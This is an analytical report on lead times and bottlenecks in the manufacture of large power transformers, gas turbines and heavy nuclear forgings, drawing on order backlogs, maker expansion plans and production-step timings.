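NIAC estimates that US factories make only about 20 percent of the large power transformers the country uses, and it wants that share to reach 50 percent by 2029. Waits in the US therefore depend heavily on factories abroad. In South Korea, a major source, HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung Heavy Industries had a combined backlog of more than $10 billion, according to EUCI. Manufacturers told NIAC that European utilities have also reserved capacity, in some cases with commitments of five to ten years. US utilities rarely sign such long contracts, partly because they don't know that far ahead which transformers they will need, so they join the queue later.

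China has the world's largest transformer industry, built to supply its own grid. Its makers produce units for 1,000-kilovolt lines, a higher voltage than any grid in the US or Europe uses. China is often estimated to have about 60 percent of world transformer capacity, but the basis for that figure is unclear, as is whether it counts both small and large units. Exports have grown quickly since the shortage began. Chinese sellers often quote lead times of about a year for large units, compared with two to four years for Western makers. These are quotes rather than measured averages, and the growth in exports may since have lengthened the Chinese lead times.

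US buyers can use little of that capacity. Wood Mackenzie expects the 2025 budget law to further limit the use of Chinese-built transformers, because the law denies tax credits to energy projects that rely too heavily on Chinese equipment. US officials also worry about the security of Chinese equipment on the grid, and utilities tend to buy from makers they have already approved.

Transformers are made in the same steps in China as in Virginia, and their insulation dries no faster there. If Chinese factories can deliver a large transformer in a year, then the longer wait for Western units comes mostly from their makers' full order books. Western makers are also expanding in China. In August 2026, a month before it announced the Gallman plant, Hitachi Energy unveiled a $300 million plan to make more power transformers and components in Hefei, in eastern China, T&D World reports.

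## Gas turbines

Buyers of large gas turbines wait even longer than buyers of transformers. Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that lead times have stretched from two years just after the pandemic to five years or more. Building the machine takes perhaps 9 to 18 months of that. The times given here for each step are rough and assume a unit of 300 to 500 megawatts and prompt delivery by suppliers.

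### How makers build a heavy-duty turbine

The rotor carries more than a dozen rows of compressor blades at one end and usually four rows of turbine blades at the other. Most makers build it from forged discs, roughly one per row, clamped together with long bolts. The discs are mostly alloy steel, though some makers use nickel alloys for the hottest ones. At full speed, one first-row blade can pull outward on its disc with a force of more than 100 tonnes. A hidden crack could burst the disc, so inspectors check each one with ultrasound. The forgings take six months to a year to arrive. The turbine maker then needs two or three months to cut slots for the blades, stack the discs and balance the rotor.

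The blades work in gas hotter than their melting point. In the newest models the gas reaches about 1,600 degrees Celsius, while nickel alloys melt at around 1,350. The blades survive because air from the compressor flows through narrow channels inside them and out through small holes, covering the surface in a cooler film.

To make those channels, a foundry moulds wax around a ceramic core. Workers or robots dip the wax in ceramic slurry seven to ten times and let each coat dry, which takes a week or more. They melt out the wax, fire the shell and pour in molten alloy under vacuum. The metal in an ordinary casting freezes into many crystals, and the boundaries between them slowly stretch and crack in a hot, spinning blade. To avoid this, the foundry lowers the mould out of the furnace's hot zone at a few millimetres a minute. The metal solidifies from the bottom up, and a narrow spiral passage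 lets only one crystal grow into the blade.

At that speed a 40-centimetre blade solidifies in two to four hours. Saville's 48 to 72 hours probably includes the heat treatment, in which the foundry holds the blade just below its melting point for a day or more to even out the alloy. Staff then dissolve the core in a hot caustic bath, X-ray the casting and scrap it if they find stray crystals or cracks. Large blades are more likely to be scrapped because they cool more slowly and less evenly. A jet-engine blade weighs a few hundred grams, while a first-row blade in a big power turbine can weigh 10 kilograms.

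Some large turbines do not use single-crystal blades. Mitsubishi has used blades in which several long crystals run from root to tip. These are easier to cast but tolerate somewhat less heat, which reduces fuel efficiency to some extent. Buyers may accept that now. Tobias Hang, head of investor relations at Siemens Energy, said that speed is "currently more critical than efficiency", according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). He was talking about what customers will pay for, though, and a manufacturer would need time to redesign and test a turbine around simpler blades.

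After casting, a workshop grinds the root of the blade to fit its slot, drills the cooling holes and sprays on two coatings. The inner metal layer resists corrosion and helps the outer one stick. The outer layer, a ceramic usually less than a millimetre thick, keeps heat out of the metal.

In final assembly, a crew lowers the rotor into the bottom half of the casing, fits the vanes and combustors, and closes the top. Some makers then run every unit at full speed without a load. Others test the first units of a model thoroughly and do most checks on later units at the customer's site.

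| Step | Rough time |
|---|---|
| Rotor forgings, from order to delivery | 6–12 months |
| Machining, stacking and balancing the rotor | 2–3 months |
| Casting a set of blades and vanes | 3–6 months |
| Machining and coating them | 1–2 months |
| Final assembly | 1–2 months |
| Factory test | 1–2 weeks |

The steps from rotor forging to the factory test must happen in sequence, except for the work on the blades, which happens while the rotor is being forged and machined. The rotor therefore limits how quickly a single turbine can be built. The blades probably do more to limit how many turbines the whole industry can finish, because so few foundries can cast them.

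Furnace time alone would not explain a shortage of blades. If each cycle takes 72 hours, a furnace casts four large blades at a time, and the foundry scraps half of them, one furnace yields about 240 good blades a year. A 400-megawatt turbine has about 90 blades in its first row. The industry can make roughly 65,000 megawatts of turbines in a year, which would need about 14,600 first-row blades and about 60 furnaces to cast them. The other rows and the vanes would multiply the number of furnaces several times, but a few hundred furnaces is a small order for an industry of this size. Cutting scrap from half to a quarter would raise output by 50 percent without new furnaces. New foundries are slow to start production mainly because staff have to learn the process and the turbine maker has to approve the castings.

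### The firms that cast the blades

When Musk said that only three companies cast blades and vanes, he probably meant Precision Castparts, Howmet Aerospace and Consolidated Precision Products, all based in the US. Doncasters, a British firm, also casts parts for large turbines. Chinese foundries supply China's turbine makers and have begun to win work from abroad.

These firms also sell to the jet engine makers GE Aerospace, Pratt & Whitney, Rolls-Royce and Safran, which are growing too. GE Aerospace (2025) reported that its commercial engine deliveries in the third quarter of 2025 were 33 percent higher than a year earlier. Deliveries of the LEAP engine, which powers many Airbus A320neo and Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, rose 40 percent. The company also received over 35 percent more material from its priority suppliers. Every extra engine needs blades, but those suppliers make many things besides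 castings, so the increase in material is indirect evidence about castings.

Existing power plants also compete for castings. A turbine that runs all the time typically needs a new first row every three to six years. On its July 2026 earnings call, GE Vernova (2026) said that one-off service orders per turbine were rising by double digits a year, partly because of higher prices. Demand for spares depends on how many turbines already exist, so it would matter less if the fleet doubled every year, because most castings would then go into new machines.

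GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, said on the same call that it had already secured much of the supply it needs to raise output by half by 2030. Unless it plans to cast far more blades itself, the foundries that supply it must expect to deliver about 50% more, so the three companies Musk cited are not a fixed cap on output.

### Order books and prices

GE Vernova reports firm gas turbine orders, which it calls its backlog, separately from slot reservations. Together they totaled 62 gigawatts (GW) at the end of September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). The total rose to 83 GW in December, 100 GW in March and 116 GW in June (GE Vernova, 2026). The June total was made up of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations, held by about 100 customers in 26 countries. By the end of September 2026, the combined total was 122 GW, according to the third-quarter results published that October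 (GE Vernova, 2026).

Buyers pay to reserve gas turbines. In the second quarter, changes in working capital added $6.4 billion to GE Vernova's cash, mainly because of down payments on orders and reservations. Because buyers commit this much money, duplicate orders probably distort the turbine queue less than the transformer queue.

Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, reported that the German manufacturer Siemens Energy's backlog of firm orders grew from 60 GW at the end of March 2026 to 69 GW at the end of June. It took orders for 15 GW in those three months and shipped 6 GW. Including reservations, it expected to have 90 to 100 GW under contract by the end of September. The company will start trading as Omterra in 2027.

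Its delivery dates are harder to pin down. Jaffe gives the wait as about three years, but at this year's output of 15 to 16 GW, the firm orders alone would last about four and a half years, until the end of 2030. Womack (2026) reports in *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* that Jessica Jensen, a regional sales executive at the company, said in April that it was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, which fits the longer estimate better. The three-year figure may apply to smaller models or allow for rising output.

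Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had a large-frame gas turbine backlog of 35 GW in June, according to Penrod (2026), *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*. Jaffe reports both 35 GW and 32 GW, the latter up from 23 GW in 2025. Cavada said Mitsubishi was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034. *三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026), a Chinese account from 凤凰网, reports that the chairman of Kawasaki Heavy Industries told Nikkei Asia that orders for its small and medium-sized turbines stretched about five years ahead.

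| Maker | Firm orders, June 2026 | With reservations | Yearly output | Delivery for new buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW | 116 GW (June), 122 GW (September) | 20 GW | 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 90–100 GW (forecast for September) | 15–16 GW | 2030–2031, or about 3 years |
| Mitsubishi (large models) | 32–35 GW | – | – | 2031–2034 |

In spring 2026, Wood Mackenzie forecast that gas turbines would cost $600 per kilowatt by 2027, up 195 percent from 2019, which implies a 2019 price of about $200 (Energy Central, *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*). GE Vernova's orders in the first half of 2026 were priced more than 20 percent above those of the previous quarter. Takao Tsukui, who runs Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' American business, told Nikkei Asia that the company's contract prices had also risen about 20 percent in a year, and blamed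 labour, materials, supply chains and interest rates.

Rising costs cannot fully explain the higher prices. Profit margins in GE Vernova's power business rose 3.2 percentage points in a year, to 18.8 percent, and the company credited higher prices and volume, which more than offset inflation. As with transformers, buyers are paying extra because capacity is scarce.

Buyers can afford to pay more for an earlier slot. Utility Dive reported that in late 2025 Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, accepted an analyst's estimate of $2,500 per kilowatt for US gas turbine orders as a fair picture of the market. That is about four times Wood Mackenzie's figure and presumably covers a complete power station, including the steam turbine that runs on the exhaust heat. If so, the gas turbine accounts for about a quarter of the cost, and paying 50 percent more for it to get an earlier slot would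 add only about 12 percent to the cost of the plant.

### How much of the wait is queue time

By Little's law, GE Vernova's 116 GW in mid-2026, at 20 GW a year, comes to an average wait of 5.8 years. The company plans to raise output to 24 GW in 2028, so the real figure should be lower:

- From mid-2026 to the end of 2027, 18 months at 20 GW a year uses up 30 GW and leaves 86 GW.
- At 24 GW a year, the remaining 86 GW takes another 3.6 years, so the last unit ships in about mid-2031.

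That is close to what the company quotes. It said in July that it had signed agreements into 2031, and *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported that the company was taking reservations for that year. The calculation leaves out a further increase to 30 GW in 2030. If the company manages that, the last unit would ship in spring 2031.

The agreement isn't an independent test, because GE Vernova presumably works out its delivery dates from the same production plan. But it means the order book and the factories' output are enough to explain a five-year wait. The delivery date would hardly change whether a turbine took six months or two years to build.

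If a turbine takes 18 months to build, a maker with an output of 20 GW a year has 30 GW in production at any moment. Work on the other 86 GW has not started. A buyer who signs in mid-2026 for delivery in mid-2031 therefore spends about three and a half of the five years in the queue. Cavada's two-year lead time from just after the pandemic is a more cautious estimate of the build time, since it may include some queueing. On that estimate, the buyer still spends three years in the queue.

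Reservations account for about half of the wait. If none of them became orders, GE Vernova could ship its 53 GW of firm orders by the end of 2028, and a new buyer would wait two and a half years. At least some will probably become orders, given the deposits. In the second quarter, customers turned reservations for 10 GW into firm orders, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

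GE Vernova said in July that it had reached an annual production rate of 20 GW, but it shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter, a rate of 12 GW a year. In January it expected to ship a total in the high teens of gigawatts during 2026 (GE Vernova 2026). Its order figures imply that it shipped about 7 GW in the first half, so it would have to ship at least 10 GW in the second to meet that forecast. Shipments vary from quarter to quarter, and a factory's production rate can rise before its deliveries do. But if shipments stayed at 12 GW a year, the June order book would take nearly ten years to clear.

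### Expansion plans

Wood Mackenzie put world orders at 110 GW in late 2025 and manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 GW a year. Manufacturers had so taken on 40 to 50 GW more than they could build in a year, which adds about eight months to the average wait. Tsukui expects orders to pass 100 GW again in 2026 and demand to stay strong into 2027.

Cavada said annual demand averaged about 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic. Today's capacity is twice that, which gives makers a reason to be careful about expanding. Siemens Energy, however, forecasts a market of 110 to 120 GW a year, of which 70 to 80 GW is a base that includes countries switching from coal to gas. If the forecast for that base is right, it would keep today's factories full even without demand from data centres. Siemens Energy sells turbines, so it has an interest in a high forecast, but it is also committing its own money to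 extra capacity.

GE Vernova plans to raise its gas turbine output from 20 GW a year in mid-2026 to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. That is a 50 percent increase in about four years, or about 10 percent a year (ln 1.5 / 4). At that rate, output would take nearly seven years to double.

Most of the expansion is new machine tools. By the second quarter, GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its existing turbine factories, and it expected to have about 400 by the end of 2026, Turbomachinery Magazine reports. Strazik said most of the capacity for 30 GW would also fit into the existing buildings. The rest of the increase should come from reorganising work to cut waste and waiting time. In July the company bought Robotech Automation, a small robotics engineering firm, to automate its factories faster. Customers' down payments fund the expansion.

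Of the three companies, only Mitsubishi has a stated plan to double its capacity for large turbines. It intends to do so in six years, between its 2024 and 2030 financial years, by investing more than 100 billion yen (about $635 million) in plants in Japan and the US. The investment looks small beside the sales it could bring. If doubling adds just 3 GW a year, the extra turbines would sell for $1.8 billion annually at $600 per kilowatt, almost three times the whole investment.

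In August, Siemens Energy described its expansion in numbers of turbines rather than gigawatts. It has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans capacity for another 15, though Jaffe gives no date for those. Even at 100 megawatts each, which is generous for a medium-sized turbine, the 15 alone would add 1.5 GW, a tenth of this year's output and far short of a doubling.

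| Maker | Planned increase | Period | Doubling time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 to 30 GW a year | mid-2026 to 2030 | nearly 7 years |
| Mitsubishi (large models) | 100 percent | financial years 2024 to 2030 | 6 years |
| Siemens Energy | 15 more medium-sized units | no date given | does not double |

If the whole industry grew 10 or 11 percent a year from 65 GW, it would reach 110 GW a year in about five years. The backlog would keep growing until then unless orders fell.

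These plans don't strongly support the floor claim, because they mostly show how fast makers want to expand rather than how fast they can. In October 2025 Strazik saw no justification for going beyond 20 GW a year, but by July 2026 he was planning for 30 GW. The company's order book had nearly doubled in those nine months, while casting and forging had not changed. The company decided to go further between those dates, and the next step is due in 2028, so the expansion time is between one and a half and three years.

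Recent growth has also been faster than the plans. GE Vernova shipped 29 turbines in the second quarter of 2026, 38 percent more than a year earlier. At that rate, output would double in a little over two years. This is weak evidence about the largest models, because one quarter is a small sample and more than half of the 29 were smaller aeroderivative machines. But it does suggest that factories with spare room can raise output quickly.

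Cavada disagrees that makers are holding back. He said the bottleneck is the capacity of the whole supply chain, "not the demand or ...". Wood Mackenzie also lists shortages of specialised workers and components among the limits. Both explanations can be true, because foundries have the same reasons as turbine makers to fear that the boom will end, so neither will build far ahead of orders.

### Signs of slowing orders

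GE Vernova's order book grew by 17 GW in the first quarter of 2026, 16 GW in the second and 6 GW in the third. If shipments were about 5 GW, it signed contracts for about 11 GW in the third quarter, roughly half as much as in each of the previous two. The trade publisher Industrial Info Resources headlined its report *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*.

GE Vernova may be signing fewer contracts because it has fewer slots to sell, rather than because demand has fallen. It expected to have sold more than half of its 2031 slots by the end of the year, and Strazik said in the summer that he needed more time before deciding when to sell slots for 2032. Its finance chief, Ken Parks, credited careful selection of orders for part of the improvement in margins, according to dpa-AFX (2026). GE Vernova also raised its forecast for the end of 2026 from 125 GW to at least 130 GW,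 which would mean adding 8 GW or more in the last three months.

Wood Mackenzie expects orders to peak in 2026, because developers are securing the turbines they need up to 2030, but Strazik says the boom is in its early stages. Even if orders do peak in 2026, the wait would not shorten for some time, because orders would have to fall by about 40 percent from their 2025 level before they dropped below what the factories can deliver.

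The main risk to demand is data centres. Tsukui's interview noted local opposition in some US states, which became a midterm election issue, and frequent construction delays. Worries about stricter US regulation of AI had also pulled down Siemens Energy's shares before its November results, according to cash.ch's *Siemens Energy will Tempo nach Rekordjahr hoch halten* (2026). According to Rhein-Zeitung's *4,1 Milliarden* (2026), its chief executive, Christian Bruch, said he saw no stronger headwind for US data centres after the elections. Orders at the company's gas business, including servicing, rose 45.9 percent to €32.8 billion in the financial year to September, according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* (2026).

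Estimates of how much turbine makers depend on data centres differ. GE Vernova says data centres account for about 20 percent of the gigawatts it has under contract, while Jensen said data-centre developers placed the bulk of Siemens Energy's new turbine orders. Part of the difference may be that utilities also buy turbines to supply data centres, and a maker can count those utilities as traditional customers. If GE Vernova lost the whole 20 percent, its June order book would shrink by 23 GW and the wait would shorten from five years to about four.

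Other buyers might take those places. Bruch said in August that the rush of data-centre orders had led other customers to put off their decisions. Mitsubishi's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, expects only a "limited" effect if some of the projected demand fails to appear (Penrod 2026, *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities*). But the company's finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, said that doubling production capacity did not mean it was "immediately seeking to book twice as many orders as before".

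## Large forgings

Gas turbine makers seem to be short of blades and of the forgings used to make rotors. In POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix*, John Shingledecker and Bobby Noble of EPRI, a research institute funded by electric utilities, named rotor forgings and blades as the main bottlenecks. They said some large turbines had shipped without a rotor or blades to keep construction on schedule, and crews fitted the missing parts on site. Reactors and the largest generators need much bigger forgings. There is less evidence on lead times for these than for transformers or turbines, because nobody seems to publish regular averages.

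### How a forge makes a reactor ring or a rotor

A reactor pressure vessel is a thick steel cylinder that holds the nuclear fuel. Manufacturers weld it together from forged rings and domes. The rotor of a large steam turbine or generator can be a single forged shaft. Japan Steel Works (JSW) forges both the vessel parts and the rotor shafts at its Muroran plant on Hokkaido, in northern Japan. The Japan Times described the work there around 2008.

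Workers melt scrap steel in an electric furnace. For a 600-tonne ingot, they fill five ladles with 120 tonnes each, blow argon through the liquid to carry away impurities, and add manganese, chromium and nickel to harden the steel. They then pour all five ladles into a single mould, generally under vacuum to remove dissolved hydrogen. Melting and pouring take a day or two. The ladles must all be ready within hours of each other, so the plant needs far more melting capacity than its yearly tonnage alone would require.

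The ingot is 4.2 metres wide and solidifies from the outside in. Carbon and other elements collect in the metal that freezes last and leave streaks of uneven steel. *How Channel Segregates Originates* (2013), a study of these streaks, found that one ingot took 27 hours to solidify and two others took 32 hours. An ingot twice as wide would take about four times as long, and a 600-tonne ingot probably takes around four days. The forge later cuts off the top and bottom, where the steel is worst. *Manufacturing of Large and Integral-Type Steel Forgings for Nuclear Steam Supply System* (1986) describes a reactor flange of at most 238 tonnes that required a 570-tonne ingot.

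A furnace then heats the ingot to roughly 1,250 degrees Celsius, and a crane and a manipulator (a giant set of tongs on rails) carry it to the press. A 14,000-tonne press pushes with a force equal to that weight. The press has to squeeze the middle of the ingot as well as the surface, to close the pores that form as the steel freezes, so wide ingots need powerful presses. After a few hours the surface is too cold to work, and the ingot goes back into the furnace. At Muroran the crew pressed and reheated each ingot five times over three weeks. Crews make a ring by punching out the centre and stretching the ring over a bar, and a rotor by drawing the ingot out into a long shaft.

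Forging at high temperature leaves coarse crystals, so the steel is heat-treated for several weeks to refine them. Machinists then cut the forging close to its final shape. The forge heats it again, quenches it in water to make it strong, and tempers it for a day or more to make it tough. According to Nuclear AMRC, a British centre for manufacturing research, rough milling of one large part can take hundreds of hours, not counting setup and inspection.

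Inspectors search the steel for flaws with ultrasound. They also cut samples from spare metal left on the forging and pull or strike them until they break. If the samples don't meet the specification, the forge has to repeat the heat treatment or scrap the part and pour a new ingot.

| Step | Rough time | What mostly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Melting and pouring | 1–2 days | Number of furnaces and ladles |
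| Solidifying | 3–5 days | Thickness |
| Reheating and pressing | 3 weeks | Thickness |
| Heat treatment after forging | 3–6 weeks | Thickness |
| Rough machining | 1–3 months | Machine tools |
| Quenching and tempering | 2–3 weeks | Thickness |
| Testing and inspection | 1–2 months | Staff and equipment |
| Finish machining | 1–2 months | Machine tools |

These estimates add up to five to ten months, including two or three months for the steps that depend on thickness. *High intensity forging for nuclear applications* (2007) describes a ring that took slightly longer, finishing 11 months after pouring. JSW made it from a 500-tonne ingot for the EPR, a French-designed reactor of 1,600 megawatts. It was the first large part from a new press, so later rings may have gone faster.

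A forged ring still needs a lot of work before it becomes part of a reactor vessel. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which buys forgings and makes vessels from them, once aimed to cut the time needed for a vessel from three years to two, according to *Heavy Manufacturing of Power Plants*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body.

### Why thickness sets the time

Heat reaches the centre of a block only by diffusion, just as water leaves a transformer's pressboard, so a block twice as thick takes four times as long to heat. The heat has twice as far to go, so it flows half as fast, and there is twice as much steel behind each square metre of surface. For a long cylinder whose surface stays at a fixed temperature, the centre completes about 90 percent of its temperature change in

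time ≈ radius² ÷ (2 × diffusivity)

Heat spreads through hot steel with a diffusivity of about 6 square millimetres per second. At that rate, a shaft 1 metre in diameter takes about 6 hours to heat through, a 2-metre shaft about 23 hours, and a 4-metre shaft almost four days. The time rises with the square of the diameter, for cooling as well as heating. Heating takes longer in real furnaces, because steel can crack if its surface gets much hotter than its centre.

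Larger ingots use furnaces more efficiently. A 4-metre ingot weighs eight times as much as a 2-metre ingot of the same proportions but takes only four times as long to heat, so it needs half as much furnace time per tonne.

Forges have found ways to reduce the delays caused by the square rule. Trapped hydrogen can crack steel from inside, and it diffuses hundreds of times more slowly than heat. Baking it out of a 2-metre rotor would take more than a year, so forges remove most of it while the steel is liquid. Machining a ring before quenching also saves time, since a wall 30 centimetres thick cools through in about an hour once its surface is cold. Some forges cast hollow ingots, whose thinner walls solidify faster.

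### The largest presses

The table lists presses of 14,000 tonnes or more. The figures come from the World Nuclear Association, and some are more than ten years old. A set is one reactor vessel with its main associated components.

| Owner | Country | Press (tonnes) | Largest ingot (tonnes) | Sets a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Steel Works | Japan | 14,000 (two) | 650–670 | 12 |
| Doosan Enerbility | South Korea | 17,000 | 540 | about 5 |
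| China First Heavy Industries | China | 15,000 | 715 | 5 |
| Shanghai Electric | China | 16,500 | 600 | 6 |
| China Erzhong | China | 16,000 | 650 | 5 |
| OMZ Izhora | Russia | 15,000 | 600 | 4 or more |
| Atommash | Russia | 15,000 | – | 5 or more |
| Larsen & Toubro | India | 15,000 (uncertain) | 300 or 600 | – |
| Bharat Forge | India | 16,000 | – | – |
| ATI | United States | 15,000 | 175 | – |

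Some of these presses do different work. The one at Atommash stamps vessel heads from steel slabs up to 38 centimetres thick, and the plant gets its large blanks from elsewhere, according to AEM-Technologies' *How nuclear reactors are made*. Bharat Forge mostly makes vehicle parts. ATI's press is powerful enough for reactor parts, but its largest ingot is half the 350 tonnes that Westinghouse gives as the minimum for the biggest components of its AP1000 reactor.

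That leaves seven presses that clearly take ingots of more than 500 tonnes. Their owners' figures add up to 37 sets a year. The World Nuclear Association also gives a combined figure of about ten sets for China's heavy plants, which would reduce the total to about 31. Construction has recently started on fewer than a dozen reactors a year, so stated capacity is around three times what reactors need. The same plants also forge rotors, parts for refineries and defence equipment, which use some of the spare capacity.

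One large press commonly makes about four pressure vessels a year alongside other work, though it could make more, according to the World Nuclear Association. Pressing time alone doesn't explain such a low figure. If each of the five pressing sessions per forging lasts three hours and a set requires 15 very large forgings, pressing a set takes 225 hours, and a press running 5,000 hours a year could handle 22 sets. These assumptions are guesses, but even if pressing a set took three times as long, the press could handle about seven a year.

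Furnaces are a tighter limit than the press. If each ingot occupies a furnace for three weeks, 15 forgings take up one large furnace for most of a year, not counting heat treatment. Each forging then occupies a large lathe or milling machine for months. To make more sets a year, a forge has to add furnaces, cranes and machine tools, but it may not need another press.

Reactor buyers accept these parts only from qualified suppliers, so few firms can start making them quickly. The widely recognised nuclear certificate from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers covers how a firm designs and makes components. Orders have also been rare since the 1980s, so most forge owners had no reason to equip for more than a few sets a year.

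### How Japan Steel Works tripled its capacity

In the mid-2000s JSW could make about four reactor vessels a year with their main components, and it held nearly 80 percent of the world market for large nuclear forgings, according to Fabricating & Metalworking's *Japanese Steelmaker Expands Forging Capacity for Nuclear Reactors* (2010). Buyers began to worry about shortages. UniStar, a US developer, reserved forgings in 2006 for a reactor it hoped to finish in 2015. Other utilities made down payments of $100 million, The Japan Times reported. Mizia (2008), in *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Reactor Pressure Vessel Acquisition Strategy*, advised the US Department of Energy to order the vessel for a planned prototype at least ten years before construction. That vessel was to be larger than any in service in the country, so an ordinary reactor probably needed less lead time.

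JSW was slow to respond because its orders had collapsed after a new German government pledged in 1998 to phase out nuclear power, and it had lost money for three years. In July 2005 its president, Masahisa Nagata, ruled out large investments because he expected orders to fall below half their peak, according to The Shashi's *Expanding steelmaking and forging capacity at Muroran, tilting to large nuclear forgings*. That history relies partly on machine-processed company filings.

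By May 2007 the company had changed its mind. World Nuclear News' *Japan Steel Works prepares for orders* reported that it planned to invest ¥40 billion across the group over two years, compared with ¥10 billion in the previous year, and wanted to supply reactor vessels to the US and China. Buyers in the two countries could order up to 56 reactors in total in the coming years. Some US companies had ordered forgings before any customer had committed to buying a reactor.

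In 2008 JSW began an expansion to triple its nuclear capacity. The first phase cost ¥50 billion (about $530 million) and finished in March 2010. According to World Nuclear News' *Links for the supply chain*, it added a forging shop with heavy cranes, heat-treatment equipment and a second 14,000-tonne press. A second phase, costing ¥30 billion, was due to finish in 2011. JSW would then be able to make about 12 sets a year, with the first extra parts leaving the factory by mid-2012. The expansion was meant to triple capacity while only doubling the number of large presses, which fits the idea that furnaces and machine tools had been the limit.

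JSW's expansion took five years, from the 2007 plan to mid-2012. Tripling is 1.58 doublings (ln 3 / ln 2), so the implied doubling time is 3.2 years. Counting from 2008 instead gives about four years and a doubling time of 2.5 years. This was a single step by one company, so it does not show that JSW could have tripled again in the next five years.

Demand fell after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, which led Japan to shut down its reactors and other countries to cancel plans for new ones. JSW expected orders to fill only 70 percent of its expanded capacity, or about 8.4 sets a year. That would have been roughly double its 2007 output, so doubling would have taken nearly five years.

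Even that was probably optimistic. In World Nuclear News' *JSW optimistic over order book*, JSW's president, Ikuo Sato, hoped for long-term overseas orders of six or seven large products a year, worth ¥45–50 billion. As a manager at Muroran, Sato had told The Japan Times that he wondered how many US plants would be built. Very few were, and UniStar never built its reactor.

The ¥80 billion expansion cost about as much as 20 months of the orders Sato hoped for, so it could have paid off with steady demand. In the year to March 2016, JSW wrote down its assets by ¥35 billion, which The Shashi attributes to the expansion. Other forging companies will remember this when they decide whether to count on the present boom lasting.

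Three Chinese companies also installed presses of 15,000 tonnes or more between late 2006 and 2009, although Nagata said any competitor would need more than five years to catch up with JSW's technology. These and JSW's second press raised the number of presses this size that can take ingots of more than 500 tonnes from at most two to six in about four years, a doubling time of 2.5 years. Doosan's press may have been a seventh, but sources disagree on its start date. The World Nuclear Association says it began operating in 2010, while World Nuclear News wrote that year that South Korea would have such a press in 2013.

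China has found it easier to get forging presses than to make every part with them, and it still buys some of its most difficult forgings from South Korea.

### Is there a shortage now?

In August 2026 Doosan signed a contract to supply eight forgings by 2029 for the steam generators of two Chinese reactors, Laiyang 5 and 6. Each forging is 5 metres in diameter and weighs up to 130 tonnes, according to World Nuclear News' *Further Chinese order for Doosan Enerbility forgings* (2026). The lead time is up to three years and four months, but the buyers may not want the parts sooner. China's State Council had approved the first two of Laiyang's six reactors only weeks earlier, and the buyers had ordered the same forgings for units 3 and 4 in 2025.

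Poland is ordering early as well. POWER (2026) reported that the state company building the country's first nuclear plant asked Westinghouse in October 2026 to begin buying long-lead items for the first AP1000, though the reactor is not due to generate power until the mid-2030s. Early orders like these could mean that forges are full, but a careful buyer would also order early if a vessel takes two or three years to make and nothing can proceed without it.

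JSW's order book suggests a recovery. Its orders for power and nuclear equipment have exceeded expectations, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF). JSW President Matsuo said the AP1000 would be a major opportunity "once construction is confirmed" and equipment makers are chosen, so JSW had yet to receive the big orders for that reactor. The company expects operating profit in its materials and engineering business to rise from ¥8.8 billion in its 2025 financial year to ¥16 billion in 2028. That would nearly double profit, but from a low level for a business that had a near-monopoly 15 years ago, and transformer makers' margins have grown far more.

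The case for a shortage is strongest for turbine rotors. A maker wouldn't normally ship a turbine without its rotor, and the EPRI experts said finding another forge might not help much, because the few forges that exist already supply several turbine makers. They did not say how long the forgings take to arrive. They also did not separate turbines that lacked a rotor from those that lacked only blades, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from forgings.

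Submarines need large forgings for their reactors and propulsion machinery, and the US Navy is building two classes at once. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the supplier base is about 70 percent smaller than in earlier shipbuilding booms. In April 2024 the Navy expected its first Columbia-class submarine to be 12 to 16 months late. That October the shipbuilder Electric Boat slowed work to match late component deliveries, according to The Maritime Executive's *Electric Boat Slows Down Sub Production Because of Delayed Parts* (2024).

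None of these accounts gives the number of late parts that were forgings, and a submarine contains many other parts from the same shrunken supplier base. Still, defence orders probably compete with civil ones for the same presses. New Equipment Digest's *Forging Begins for New Nuclear Reactor Parts* reports that Framatome's French forge, one of a handful certified for the main structural parts of reactors, also makes parts for nuclear-powered defence systems.

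### New forges and expansions

The largest project with a stated date is in Sheffield, England. Sheffield Forgemasters first planned a £140 million, 15,000-tonne press to make parts for civil reactors. In June 2010 a new UK government cancelled an £80 million loan for it in spending cuts (World Nuclear News, *Forgemasters trials hollow ingot casting*). The Ministry of Defence bought the company in 2021 and is now paying for a £1.3 billion rebuilding programme, mainly for defence work. The programme includes a machine shop with 24 new machines and a 13,000-tonne press, which is slightly too small to be included in the table above.

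By May 2025 contractors were laying the foundations for a £138 million forge building, according to BLM Forum's *Major open die forge project enters second phase* (2025). Steelwork began in 2026, and Sheffield Forgemasters expected to complete the frame by the end of that year (*Steelwork assembly starts on UK’s largest Open Die Forge*, 2026). Installing the press should start in July 2027 and take about 12 months. The project should therefore take about three years from foundations to a working press, similar to the time needed for a new large-transformer factory.

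The delay comes from demolition, piling and construction, which are mostly labour, rather than from the press itself. Sheffield Forgemasters (2025) said in September that more than 8,500 tonnes of components were in storage. A Japanese firm had built them at least 22 months before assembly could start. The project has no commercial reason, though, to finish ahead of the Navy's schedule.

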